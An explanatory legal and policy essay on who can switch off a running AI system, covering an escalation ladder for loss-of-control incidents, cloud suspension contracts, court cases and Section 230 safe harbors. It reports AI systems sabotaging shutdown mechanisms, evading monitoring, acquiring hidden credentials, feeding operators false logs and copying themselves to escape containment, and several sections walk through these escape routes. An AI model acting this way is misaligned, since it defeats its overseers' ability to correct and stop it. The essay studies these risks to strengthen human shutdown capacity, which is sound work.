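# Private power to shut down AI systems: company discretion, liability protection or legal duty

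## Who can switch off a running AI system

An AI system in everyday use is software running on computers in one or more data centres. It depends on one company to supply the model and on others to rent out the machines, house them, connect them to the internet and supply electricity. Most of these companies can stop all or part of the system by withdrawing what they supply. This practical ability is shutdown power, and a company can have it whether or not any law grants it.

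*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The lack of such requirements matters more as companies put AI agents to work, because agents carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as email accounts, web browsers and payment services. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

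### Where a system runs and who controls each layer

The model in such a system is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google produces the file by training the model on large clusters of specialised chips. To use the model, somebody loads the weights onto chips again, and those chips compute replies to requests that users send over the internet. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, points out that, as a result, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

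A developer's control over a running model depends on how it distributes the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer can close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. If the developer has licensed the weights for private use, or published them, the model runs on other people's machines and the developer may have no way to shut it down.

The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model, for instance a bank with an automated assistant. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a model tries to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. The deployer often controls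 these permissions, though different parties may hold different ones.

Some control lies with the infrastructure firms that supply what an AI system runs on. A cloud provider rents out computing power and can suspend a customer's account or stop a single job on its machines. A data-centre operator runs the building, its cooling and its internal power supply. In a colocation centre, customers bring their own servers, so the operator can cut power to a customer's racks but usually cannot see what the servers are computing. Network carriers connect the building to the rest of the internet. If they cut the links, the system keeps computing in isolation. The electricity utility normally serves the whole site, so disconnecting the site takes every other customer in the building offline as well.

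One company can occupy several of these layers. Google develops models, designs chips and runs both a cloud service and data centres. In other cases, each layer has a different owner, and the firm that supplies the electricity may not know whose model is running.

Chipmakers are a special case because buyers operate the hardware themselves. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 statement from the leading maker of AI chips, denies that its chips contain a remote off-switch and opposes adding one, arguing that hackers would exploit it. After a sale, the company offers diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and software patches, with the user's consent. Customers choose whether to install its monitoring service for data centres, which, according to NVIDIA, can read data from the chips but cannot change how they operate. TechSpot concluded that the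 company might see that its chips had turned up in a forbidden country and still have no technical means of turning them off. Much of this rests on the word of NVIDIA, which has commercial reasons to make these claims, although it does publish the monitoring program's source code for inspection.

A chipmaker's leverage today is mainly that it can withhold new chips and updates, but doing so does not stop a system that is already running. The exception is hardware that the chipmaker operates itself. NVIDIA runs hundreds of thousands of its own processors through its DGX Cloud service, and for those processors it is in the same position as a cloud provider.

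The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would change this only slightly. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence legislation. The wording quoted on a supporters' page, *The Chip Security Act*, only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, although the page itself claims that the bill forbids them. Location records could still help in an emergency, because responders have to find the hardware before anyone can switch it off.

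### The escalation ladder

The emergency at the centre of this debate is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines it more narrowly, as a situation in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this narrower definition. RAND's definition is more useful for thinking about shutdown because it also covers the early stage, when a phone call to a data centre might still be enough to stop the system.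 Colgan and colleagues also use RAND's definition, and they distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary malfunction, where there is still an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
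|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or digital keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
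| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

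The ladder does not include chipmakers, which fits their limited control over chips already sold. Its early rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in testing can get around monitoring, and cases in which agents acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. The bottom rung, disconnecting a data centre from the grid, is also less decisive than it looks, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. The white paper calls the grid "at best a weak backstop" and also questions whether US officials could lawfully order a fast disconnection.

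An invented case illustrates the problem. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments that it calls consulting fees. The developer cannot stop it, because the licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Withdrawing credentials also fails, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list. The firm notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

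Infrastructure firms matter most when the people nearest the model fail to stop it, because only the data centre's landlord, the network carriers and the power utility are then left to do so. Colgan and colleagues name four ways that can happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that a shutdown is justified, which is likely because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues think an adversarial system would try to cause all four at once.

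A data-centre operator can cut power to a rack without the developer's passwords, an accurate log or the model's cooperation. Perez reviews experiments in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. He cautions that such tests are stylised and cannot show how common the behaviour is. The results still suggest that shutdown should depend on controls the agent cannot alter, and infrastructure firms hold several of these.

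### What a shutdown leaves behind

According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of an agentic system, but none of them can halt all of it. Copies are the most obvious gap, because if a cloud provider closes one account, a second copy with another provider keeps running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres once responders have traced it there, for example through its internet address. They are unsure whether a system that has spread across personal computers can be shut down at all. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

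Even when a system has no copies, some of what it started continues after it is switched off. Perez points to scheduled tasks and to instructions already sent. A bank that received a payment request a minute before the shutdown will still process it. Shutdown also does not undo completed actions. In one of his scenarios, an agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants need days to recover after the agent stops.

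Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident by targeting the data centres, networks and power that the system depends on, from neutralisation, which removes the threat itself. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and these could start up again once the infrastructure firms restore service. On this view, a firm that cuts off a customer gives others time to find the remaining copies, but someone still has to do that work.

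### Legal terms and the three options

Suppose a cloud provider sees signs that a customer's agent is attacking hospital networks and cuts the customer off for a day. This is a suspension, a temporary cut-off of a customer, account, workload or facility. If the signs were misleading, the suspension was a wrongful shutdown, a term that also covers cut-offs that are too broad or improperly motivated. The customer may sue for the day's lost business. Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for such a loss.

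Immunity removes a provider's legal responsibility for a whole class of acts, so the customer's claim fails even if the provider made a bad mistake. A safe harbor protects a firm from specified lawsuits if the firm meets stated conditions. One common condition is good faith, which means acting for the honest purpose the law protects. A provider that cut off a customer to help a rival would not qualify. Some laws also require the firm's belief to be reasonable, and a provider that sincerely but foolishly misread a routine alert could fail that test.

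A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop or restrict an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on. A government can also impose a capability duty, which requires a firm to keep the technical means of stopping a system ready before any emergency, much as fire rules require a building's owner to maintain the sprinklers. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty for high-risk AI systems, which must have a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

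Lawmakers have three basic options for dealing with the shutdown power of infrastructure firms, and they can combine them.

Lawmakers can leave shutdown decisions to AI companies. Each company sets out in its contracts when it may suspend a customer and judges for itself whether a case meets those terms. Officials can share warnings and ask for help, but no special AI law compels the company to act. If it suspends a customer without a contractual right to do so, the ordinary rules of liability apply.

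Another option is a safe harbor, which protects firms from lawsuits when they suspend a system in good faith. The company still decides whether to suspend the system, but the safe harbor can reduce its liability for doing so. The legislature decides which lawsuits to block and what a firm must do to qualify, such as recording its reasons, notifying an authority or restoring service by a deadline. If a supplier meets these conditions, its customers cannot recover their losses through the blocked lawsuits.

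Finally, lawmakers can require firms to shut down a system when a government orders it. The statute specifies which official or court may issue the order, what evidence justifies it and what the penalty is for ignoring it. It can also require firms to maintain the ability to carry out such an order. Perez proposes both a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone can halt an agentic system and a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure.

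## The case for leaving the decision to the firms

Cloud providers already suspend customers under ordinary contracts for unpaid bills, spam, fraud and hacked machines. The case for discretion is that the same arrangements would work against a dangerous AI system, so lawmakers have little need to create new ones.

Providers start with better information than officials. They know how many machines a customer rents, how much data leaves those machines and who has complained. They can see more when the customer uses the provider's own AI services. Google Cloud runs automated tools to look for abuse and may log a customer's prompts for review, and Microsoft may run automated classifiers for the same purpose under its *For Online Services* terms. Providers see less when a customer rents plain machines and loads its own model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to access customers' content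 except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law, so it would often have to judge from outside signs such as traffic and complaints.

Providers can also act within minutes, because a company needs no warrant or hearing to enforce its own contract. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote in CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (2021) that providers enforce some of their rules automatically, and that AWS normally acts only against the infrastructure involved in a violation. A provider can therefore stop one machine without shutting down the customer's other systems, such as payroll.

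Separate decisions also limit the damage from a mistake. If one provider misreads the evidence, only its own customer loses service, whereas a mistaken government order to all providers would affect customers of every provider. Firms can also set different rules. Microsoft bars US police departments from using Azure's facial recognition and may suspend a customer immediately for breaking that rule. A customer who thinks a provider's rules are too strict can look for another.

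Finally, firms lose revenue when they cut off a paying customer, which gives them a reason not to overuse the power. Leong's (2024) *What Is the Risk of Actually Losing Your Cloud Provider?* put the probability of a sudden suspension or termination as very low. That is reassuring for customers, but less so for anyone who hopes providers will step in during an emergency.

### What the contracts allow

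The table compares the published standard terms of the three largest Western cloud providers: the AWS Customer Agreement of June 2026, Google Cloud's terms of October 2025, and Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement of March 2019, which was still on the company's website in September 2026.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Security risk to AWS or any third party; possible harm to other customers; possible liability or fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | Breach of the acceptable use policy or other terms; protecting customer data from intruders; non-payment | Breach of the acceptable use policy; protecting Google's services or other customers; suspected intrusion; legal compliance; breach of use restrictions; late payment |
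| Notice | Suspension can start as soon as AWS sends an email | Advance notice, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once; 30 days for non-payment | 24 hours to correct a policy breach; no advance notice on urgent grounds |
| Scope | Any part of the service, or all of it | The minimum necessary part | Any part of the service, or all of it |
| Restoration | No stated duty to restore service | Suspension lasts only while the reason for it exists | Google lifts the suspension once the customer has fixed the problem or the circumstances have passed |
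| Cap on damages | Fees paid for the relevant services over 12 months | Fees paid for the relevant service over 12 months | Fees paid for the relevant services over 12 months |

Google has revised its terms several times since October 2025, but Google Cloud's change log, which runs to June 2026, lists no change to the section on suspending customers for misuse. The September revision recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks contract changes, doesn't list one either. The AWS damages cap was still in place in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

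Most of these clauses would cover an agent that attacks other people's computers, though nobody wrote them with loss of control in mind. AWS may act on a security risk to "any third party", which would include a hospital that has never dealt with Amazon. Microsoft forbids any attempt to break into or disrupt a network. An AWS customer could not easily defend itself by saying the agent acted alone, because AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it.

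Google may suspend immediately to protect its own services, its infrastructure, its other customers and their users. If the hospital is none of these, Google would have to rely on the agent's breach of the acceptable use policy, which the customer normally has 24 hours to correct. Yet Google may also suspend immediately for a breach of its use restrictions, and those restrictions include a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. On a literal reading, Google can therefore skip the 24 hours for any breach of the policy. A court might resist that reading because it would leave the grace period with almost no purpose. In October 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change that extended the use restrictions to customers' AI agents, which strengthens Google's case for acting immediately against an agent.

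The contracts are harder to apply to an agent that has not yet harmed anyone. Such an agent might rent more and more machines and copy itself onto them while the charges to the customer's card keep going through. To the provider, this may look like a growing business. AWS has the most room to act, because it only has to reasonably determine that the use *could* harm its systems or expose somebody to liability. Microsoft and Google would have to find a rule violation or a threat to their own services.

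The AWS agreement also makes it easier for the company to cooperate informally with officials. AWS may terminate a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request is less than an order, so a phone call from an official could be enough to give AWS the contractual right to end the service, though the clause does not oblige it to do so.

### What a wrongly suspended customer could still claim

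A customer could argue that the provider broke the contract. Under the AWS agreement, the customer would have to show that AWS's judgment was unreasonable. A Microsoft customer could also complain that a suspension was too broad. Microsoft and Google both commit to ending a suspension when the reason for it ends, so their customers could complain that one lasted too long.

A customer that won that argument would recover very little money. Suppose a customer pays AWS $100,000 a month and earns $1 million a day from a service it runs there. AWS misreads an alert and suspends the account for three days, and the customer loses $3 million in revenue. The damages cap is $1.2 million, but the customer would probably recover far less, because the agreement separately excludes lost revenue and any loss from the service being unavailable. It might recover the fees for the three idle days, about $10,000,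 if AWS charged for them. Microsoft and Google Cloud also exclude lost revenue.

Some claims survive these limits. None of the companies can exclude liability where the law forbids it, and Google's terms exempt fraud from its cap. For customers in the European Union, AWS lifts its limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A provider that invented a security threat to help a rival would therefore risk far greater liability than one that made an honest mistake.

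The most valuable remedy would be an order to restore service. Google's terms preserve the customer's right to seek one. AWS sends most disputes with American customers to arbitration. The arbitrator can issue an injunction, but the customer must first send a formal letter describing its claim, and a business losing $1 million a day may not be able to wait.

This considerably strengthens the case for discretion. A cloud provider already has something close to a safe harbor against claims by its own customers, even without legislation, so fear of a ruinous lawsuit from a suspended customer is a weak excuse for doing nothing.

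The largest customers may have better terms, however. According to CloudPundit, customers who negotiate an enterprise agreement instead of clicking to accept standard terms can obtain more time to correct a breach, often escape automated enforcement and get the benefit of the doubt. Google Cloud's published terms do not apply to customers who have signed a separate offline agreement for the same account. A leading AI developer is the kind of customer that negotiates, so the published terms may be a poor guide to what a provider could do to it.

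### Parler v. AWS

The best-known US court test of a cloud suspension involved Parler, a social network that ran on AWS and was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that over the preceding weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler could not moderate such material adequately. AWS suspended the account late on 10 January, and the site went offline.

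Parler sued the next day in federal court in Seattle and asked for an order to restore service. It made three claims:

- AWS had conspired with Twitter, a competitor of Parler, in breach of antitrust law.
- AWS had broken the contract by failing to give Parler 30 days to put things right.
- AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business relationships.

On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to grant Parler a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order made before trial. To get one, Parler had to show, among other things, that it was likely to succeed or at least had serious questions to raise. On antitrust, the judge found almost no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together. AWS did not host Twitter's main feed, so it could not have treated the two networks differently in the way Parler alleged.

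The contract claim failed because the 30-day period Parler relied on applied to only one way of ending the agreement. Another clause allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately when a customer was in breach, and Parler did not deny that the posts broke the rules. The interference claim also failed, since Parler had not shown that AWS did anything it had no right to do. The judge accepted that Parler faced serious harm but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She also rejected the argument that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

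Parler returned with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut-off. In March it dropped the federal case and sued in Washington state court, with new claims including defamation and unfair business practices. Amazon moved that case to federal court, and Judge Rothstein sent it back in September 2021.

The January ruling is encouraging for supporters of discretion. AWS cut off Parler's entire business on about a day's notice, and the court declined to reverse the decision. But the case was easier than a suspected loss of control would be. The posts were public and Parler did not dispute what they said, whereas a customer whose AI agent is suspected of going rogue may insist that nothing is wrong, and the provider may have only ambiguous traffic records. The ruling was also provisional and did not finally decide whether AWS had broken the contract.

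AWS has since narrowed its termination rights slightly. In 2021 it could terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Under the June 2026 agreement, it may do so only if the problem cannot be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. Parler's argument about notice would be stronger today against a termination, but not against a suspension.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

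In September 2025 Microsoft used its discretion against a much more powerful customer. On 6 August the *Guardian* had reported, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. The company said its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

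The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using, and did not read the customer's files. The records supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September, Reuters reported that Microsoft had disabled a set of cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, acting on preliminary evidence while the review was still open (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

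Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the argument for discretion to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that Microsoft was not a government or a country and that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". No court or regulator had ordered the suspension, and it was narrow, since Microsoft left its other work for the ministry in place.

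The episode shows that a provider will sometimes give up a government's business on principle, and that it can find a breach without reading a customer's data. It is a much weaker model for an emergency, because it took journalists to uncover the problem and fifty days passed between the newspaper report and the suspension.

Differences between firms stop one provider's mistake from spreading, but they also let a customer escape a provider's correct decision by moving to another firm. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move its data to AWS, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The digital rights group EFF had written to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments and received no substantive answer from either. Moving a military archive takes planning, but a capable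 AI agent might already have an account with the second provider.

Microsoft has since changed its general policy in response to the dispute. ynet's *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026) reported in June that the company would apply stricter human rights checks to security customers worldwide and open new channels for employees to report concerns. The restrictions may also have affected people outside the original dispute. In October, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that they were complicating an American prosecution over the attacks of 7 October 2023, in which the defendant wanted the court to halt the authentication of six recordings.

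### Why the argument does not carry over to utilities

The case for discretion depends on a private contract that gives the supplier wide grounds to stop service. Other infrastructure firms may have the right to act but lack the information to use it well. A colocation operator usually has an acceptable use policy, but it cannot see what its customers' servers are computing. Network carriers often have the same difficulty.

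An electricity utility also lacks the right. In the United States, a regulated utility typically has a monopoly on delivering power in its area and, in return, a duty to serve. It must supply every customer who meets the conditions in its published tariff, a schedule of prices and rules that a public regulator approves, and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. It may disconnect a customer only on the grounds in that tariff and related regulations, such as unpaid bills, meter tampering, dangerous wiring or equipment that disturbs the supply to others.

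A data centre that pays its bills and maintains its equipment gives the utility none of these grounds for disconnection, whatever its servers are doing. Tariffs commonly allow immediate disconnection when there is a danger to life or property, but their drafters had electrical hazards in mind. A utility that used such a clause against a rogue agent would be relying on an untested legal theory, and it would also cut power to every other tenant in the building. Some large customers accept interruptions in exchange for cheaper electricity, but those agreements cover grid shortages.

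Public utilities face constitutional limits too. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that customers of a city-owned utility had a property interest in continued service because state law allowed disconnection only for cause. The utility therefore had to tell them how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. The case concerned households and disputed charges, and an emergency might justify a faster procedure. Still, the ruling left the utility much less discretion than Brad Smith would give companies, which in his view decide whom to supply.

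A utility could ask its regulator to add a ground for disconnecting dangerous AI systems. The regulator would then decide when the utility may act, so the policy would no longer leave the decision to the firm.

### Objections and replies

Every suspension clause in these contracts allows a provider to suspend service, but none requires it to look for dangerous systems or to act when it finds one. AWS's contract provides that failing to enforce a term does not waive the company's right to enforce it later, so AWS loses nothing under the contract by waiting. A provider that never investigates may be safer, legally and commercially, than one that investigates and makes a mistake.

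Defenders of discretion can reply that providers have their own reasons to look for harmful agents. An agent that breaks into computers may attack the provider's other customers, fill its network with hostile traffic or pay with stolen cards. Providers run abuse departments because ignoring these problems is expensive. This argument is strong for easily noticed attacks on the provider or its customers, but weaker when the victims are elsewhere and the agent pays its bills. Whether a firm would then suspend the agent in time depends on how it weighs its own losses against everyone else's.

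The more direct conflict of interest is financial. According to CloudPundit, providers try to avoid terminating customers over policy violations because they want the revenue, and they give more latitude to customers who spend heavily. The cloud companies also invest in the developers they host. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is also a major investor in Anthropic. A provider that suspended its partner's main model, possibly on evidence the partner disputed, would lose sales and reduce the value of its own shareholding.

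One answer is that an investor also has a great deal to lose from a catastrophe, and another is that the dangerous system may belong to a company in which it has no stake. The mid-sized firm in the scenario of Colgan and colleagues, which adapted a licensed model for cyber operations, would have no cloud giant among its shareholders, and a provider would lose little by cutting it off. Both answers have some force, but the conflict is greatest when a leading developer's own system goes wrong, and neither answer removes it then. The Microsoft withdrawal does not settle the matter either, because the company withdrew only one set of services from one unit. Critics also object on democratic grounds that unelected executives should not make decisions this large, even if their firms have no financial stake.

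Claims by outsiders are the hardest to predict. A damages cap binds only the customer who accepted it, so it would not stop a suit by a patient injured when a hospital's AI system is shut down, or by a company that loses orders because its supplier lost its cloud account. These people would have to persuade a court that the provider owed them a duty of care, and courts are generally more willing to find one for physical injury than for lost profits. People harmed by an agent that was left running might also sue, arguing that the provider ignored clear warnings. There is little precedent for either kind of claim when the cause is an autonomous AI system.

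The firms have tried to pass this risk to their customers. AWS customers must cover the company's losses from third-party claims about their use of the service. Microsoft tells customers to design their applications so that an interruption does not make people unsafe, and requires them to pay for claims arising from high-risk uses even when Microsoft is accused of negligence. Google Cloud forbids uses in which a failure could be expected to cause death or injury. But promises to pay protect the firms only if the customer has the money, and a business whose agent has attacked several hundred organisations may soon be bankrupt.

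## The case for protecting good-faith suspensions from lawsuits

A contractual damages cap protects a cloud provider against claims by its customers but not by outsiders, such as an injured hospital patient. A statute can block both kinds of claim. The argument for such a safe harbor is that a firm with ambiguous evidence will hesitate to suspend an AI agent if a mistake could cost it millions, and a dangerous agent will keep doing damage in the meantime.

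Suppose, for illustration, that a provider sees a one-in-five chance that a customer's agent is attacking outsiders. If the agent is attacking them and stays online, the provider expects to lose $5 million through clean-up and departing customers. If the agent is innocent, suspending it will cost the provider $2 million in lawsuits. Suspension therefore saves an expected $1 million (0.2 × $5 million) but costs an expected $1.6 million (0.8 × $2 million), so the provider waits. If a safe harbor cut the legal bill to $250,000, the expected cost would fall to $200,000 and the provider would suspend the agent.

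Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act is the closest existing American model for protecting firms that suspend AI systems. It protects firms from lawsuits when they block online content. Congress added Section 230 in 1996, and it is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

### What Section 230(c)(2) covers

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted the origins of the provision. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not screen what it carried, was not responsible for offensive content it knew nothing about. Four years later a New York state court held that Prodigy, a rival that screened its bulletin boards, had taken on greater liability by doing so. Together, the rulings made it legally safer for a company not to screen content.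 Cloud providers have a similar reason today not to look too closely at their customers' agents.

Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Subsection (c)(2) protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", and its two subparagraphs cover different acts.

Subparagraph (A) covers action that a firm takes voluntarily and in good faith to restrict access to, or the availability of, material that it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". The test is the firm's own opinion of the material, but the firm must also act in good faith. The subparagraph does not protect a firm that calls material objectionable while privately thinking it harmless.

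Subparagraph (B), which does not mention good faith, covers giving others the technical means to restrict access to the same material. Antivirus software is a typical example. A cloud provider could rely on (B) if it sold its customers a filter for blocking hostile agents, but it would have to rely on (A) if it suspended an agent itself.

Neither subparagraph limits whose lawsuits it blocks, so in principle the injured patient's claim fails along with the customer's. But federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law still apply, so a provider that read its customers' traffic to find a rogue agent could face a wiretapping claim.

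The more famous provision, (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider as the publisher of someone else's information. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, an overview for members of Congress, notes that an influential appeals court decision applied the provision to choices about whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. A cloud provider might prefer (c)(1) because it has no good-faith condition. But the provider would have to persuade a court that renting out machines is a form of publishing, which is a weak argument when the customer is running a private agent.

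### Zango, Enigma and the problem of motive

The early test of (B) involved Zango, a company that offered free videos, games and music to people who installed its software and accepted advertising. Kaspersky's security program classified the software as adware and blocked it. Zango sued for interference with its contracts, among other things, and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009).

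The court first held that Kaspersky, a seller of antivirus software, provided an interactive computer service, because customers' programs fetched updates from its servers and the definition requires only that multiple users have access to a server. It then applied subparagraph (B), so it did not need to examine Kaspersky's good faith. It also rejected Zango's argument that Section 230 does not cover business claims. The judges reasoned that users who disliked Kaspersky's choices could uninstall the program and buy another.

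Zango had failed to argue in time that its software was not "objectionable", so the court did not decide how broadly the term applies. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a firm could use the same protection to block a competitor "or merely at its malicious whim", and that users who did not know about the blocking would have no reason to switch.

The competitor case came ten years later. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sold security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" to include software that users did not seem to like, and began blocking Enigma's two most popular programs. Enigma claimed that the new criteria were a pretext for taking its customers. The trial judge read *Zango* as giving Malwarebytes complete discretion and dismissed the case.

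The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. The majority rejected Enigma's argument that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material. It thought Congress had probably meant the phrase to capture unwanted content that nobody could identify in the 1990s, and suggested that spam, malware and adware could fit. But it held that a firm cannot rely on the phrase if it objects to software because the software benefits a competitor. Congress had given firms this discretion partly to protect competition, so the majority would not let them use it to suppress rivals.

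Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute contains no exception for competitors. She argued that if Congress wrote the protection too broadly, Congress should fix it. Her reading is closer to the text, at least under (B). The majority's result is easier to defend under (A), because blocking a rival to take its customers is hard to call good faith.

Enigma could continue its case because it had alleged specific facts suggesting that Malwarebytes acted from a bad motive, even though it had not proved that motive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell their own AI models, so a developer they suspend could make the same kind of allegation. A stronger product would make the developer's allegation look more plausible.

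In its second *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* ruling (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered a different issue, whether Malwarebytes could be liable for false advertising for labelling Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat". A majority held that when a security company uses these words, they are closer to statements of fact than to opinions, so a court can test whether they are true. It thought "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to test. Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that the ruling would discourage security firms from identifying dangerous software.

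The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* argued that the risk of liability in borderline cases could make companies too cautious about blocking real threats, and that defamation claims might follow. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, the law professor Eric Goldman saw no way for Enigma to win in the end, partly because the courts had not yet decided whether a threat label is the kind of commercial speech that the advertising law governs.

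The 2023 ruling matters to a cloud provider that has to explain a suspension, although it did not interpret Section 230. A provider that tells customers a competitor's agent is "malicious" could face a separate lawsuit over the statement. Saying "We have suspended this account while we investigate unusual traffic" is safer, but less useful to other providers that need to know whether to look for the same agent.

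### The state of the shield in late 2026

On 10 August 2026 the same court made the protection less valuable to the companies that rely on it. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss several claims under Section 230. According to the opinion, which FindLaw has published, Section 230 provides "a defense to liability", not immunity from suit.

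A trial judge can still dismiss a claim at the start. But if the judge wrongly refuses, the company may have to go through the whole case before an appeals court corrects the mistake. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) argues that early dismissal is the main benefit of Section 230, because the cost of litigation can force a company to give in even when it would eventually win. He also cites the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says the Ninth Circuit judges misread the history of the phrase "no cause of action may be brought".

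EFF also criticised the ruling, and drew a comparison with government officials, who can appeal at once when a judge denies them qualified immunity, so that they can do their jobs without fear of being sued. An engineer deciding at three in the morning whether to suspend an agent needs similar protection. The three largest Western cloud companies are headquartered in California and Washington, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts. These companies can afford a long case, but a small data-centre operator may not be able to.

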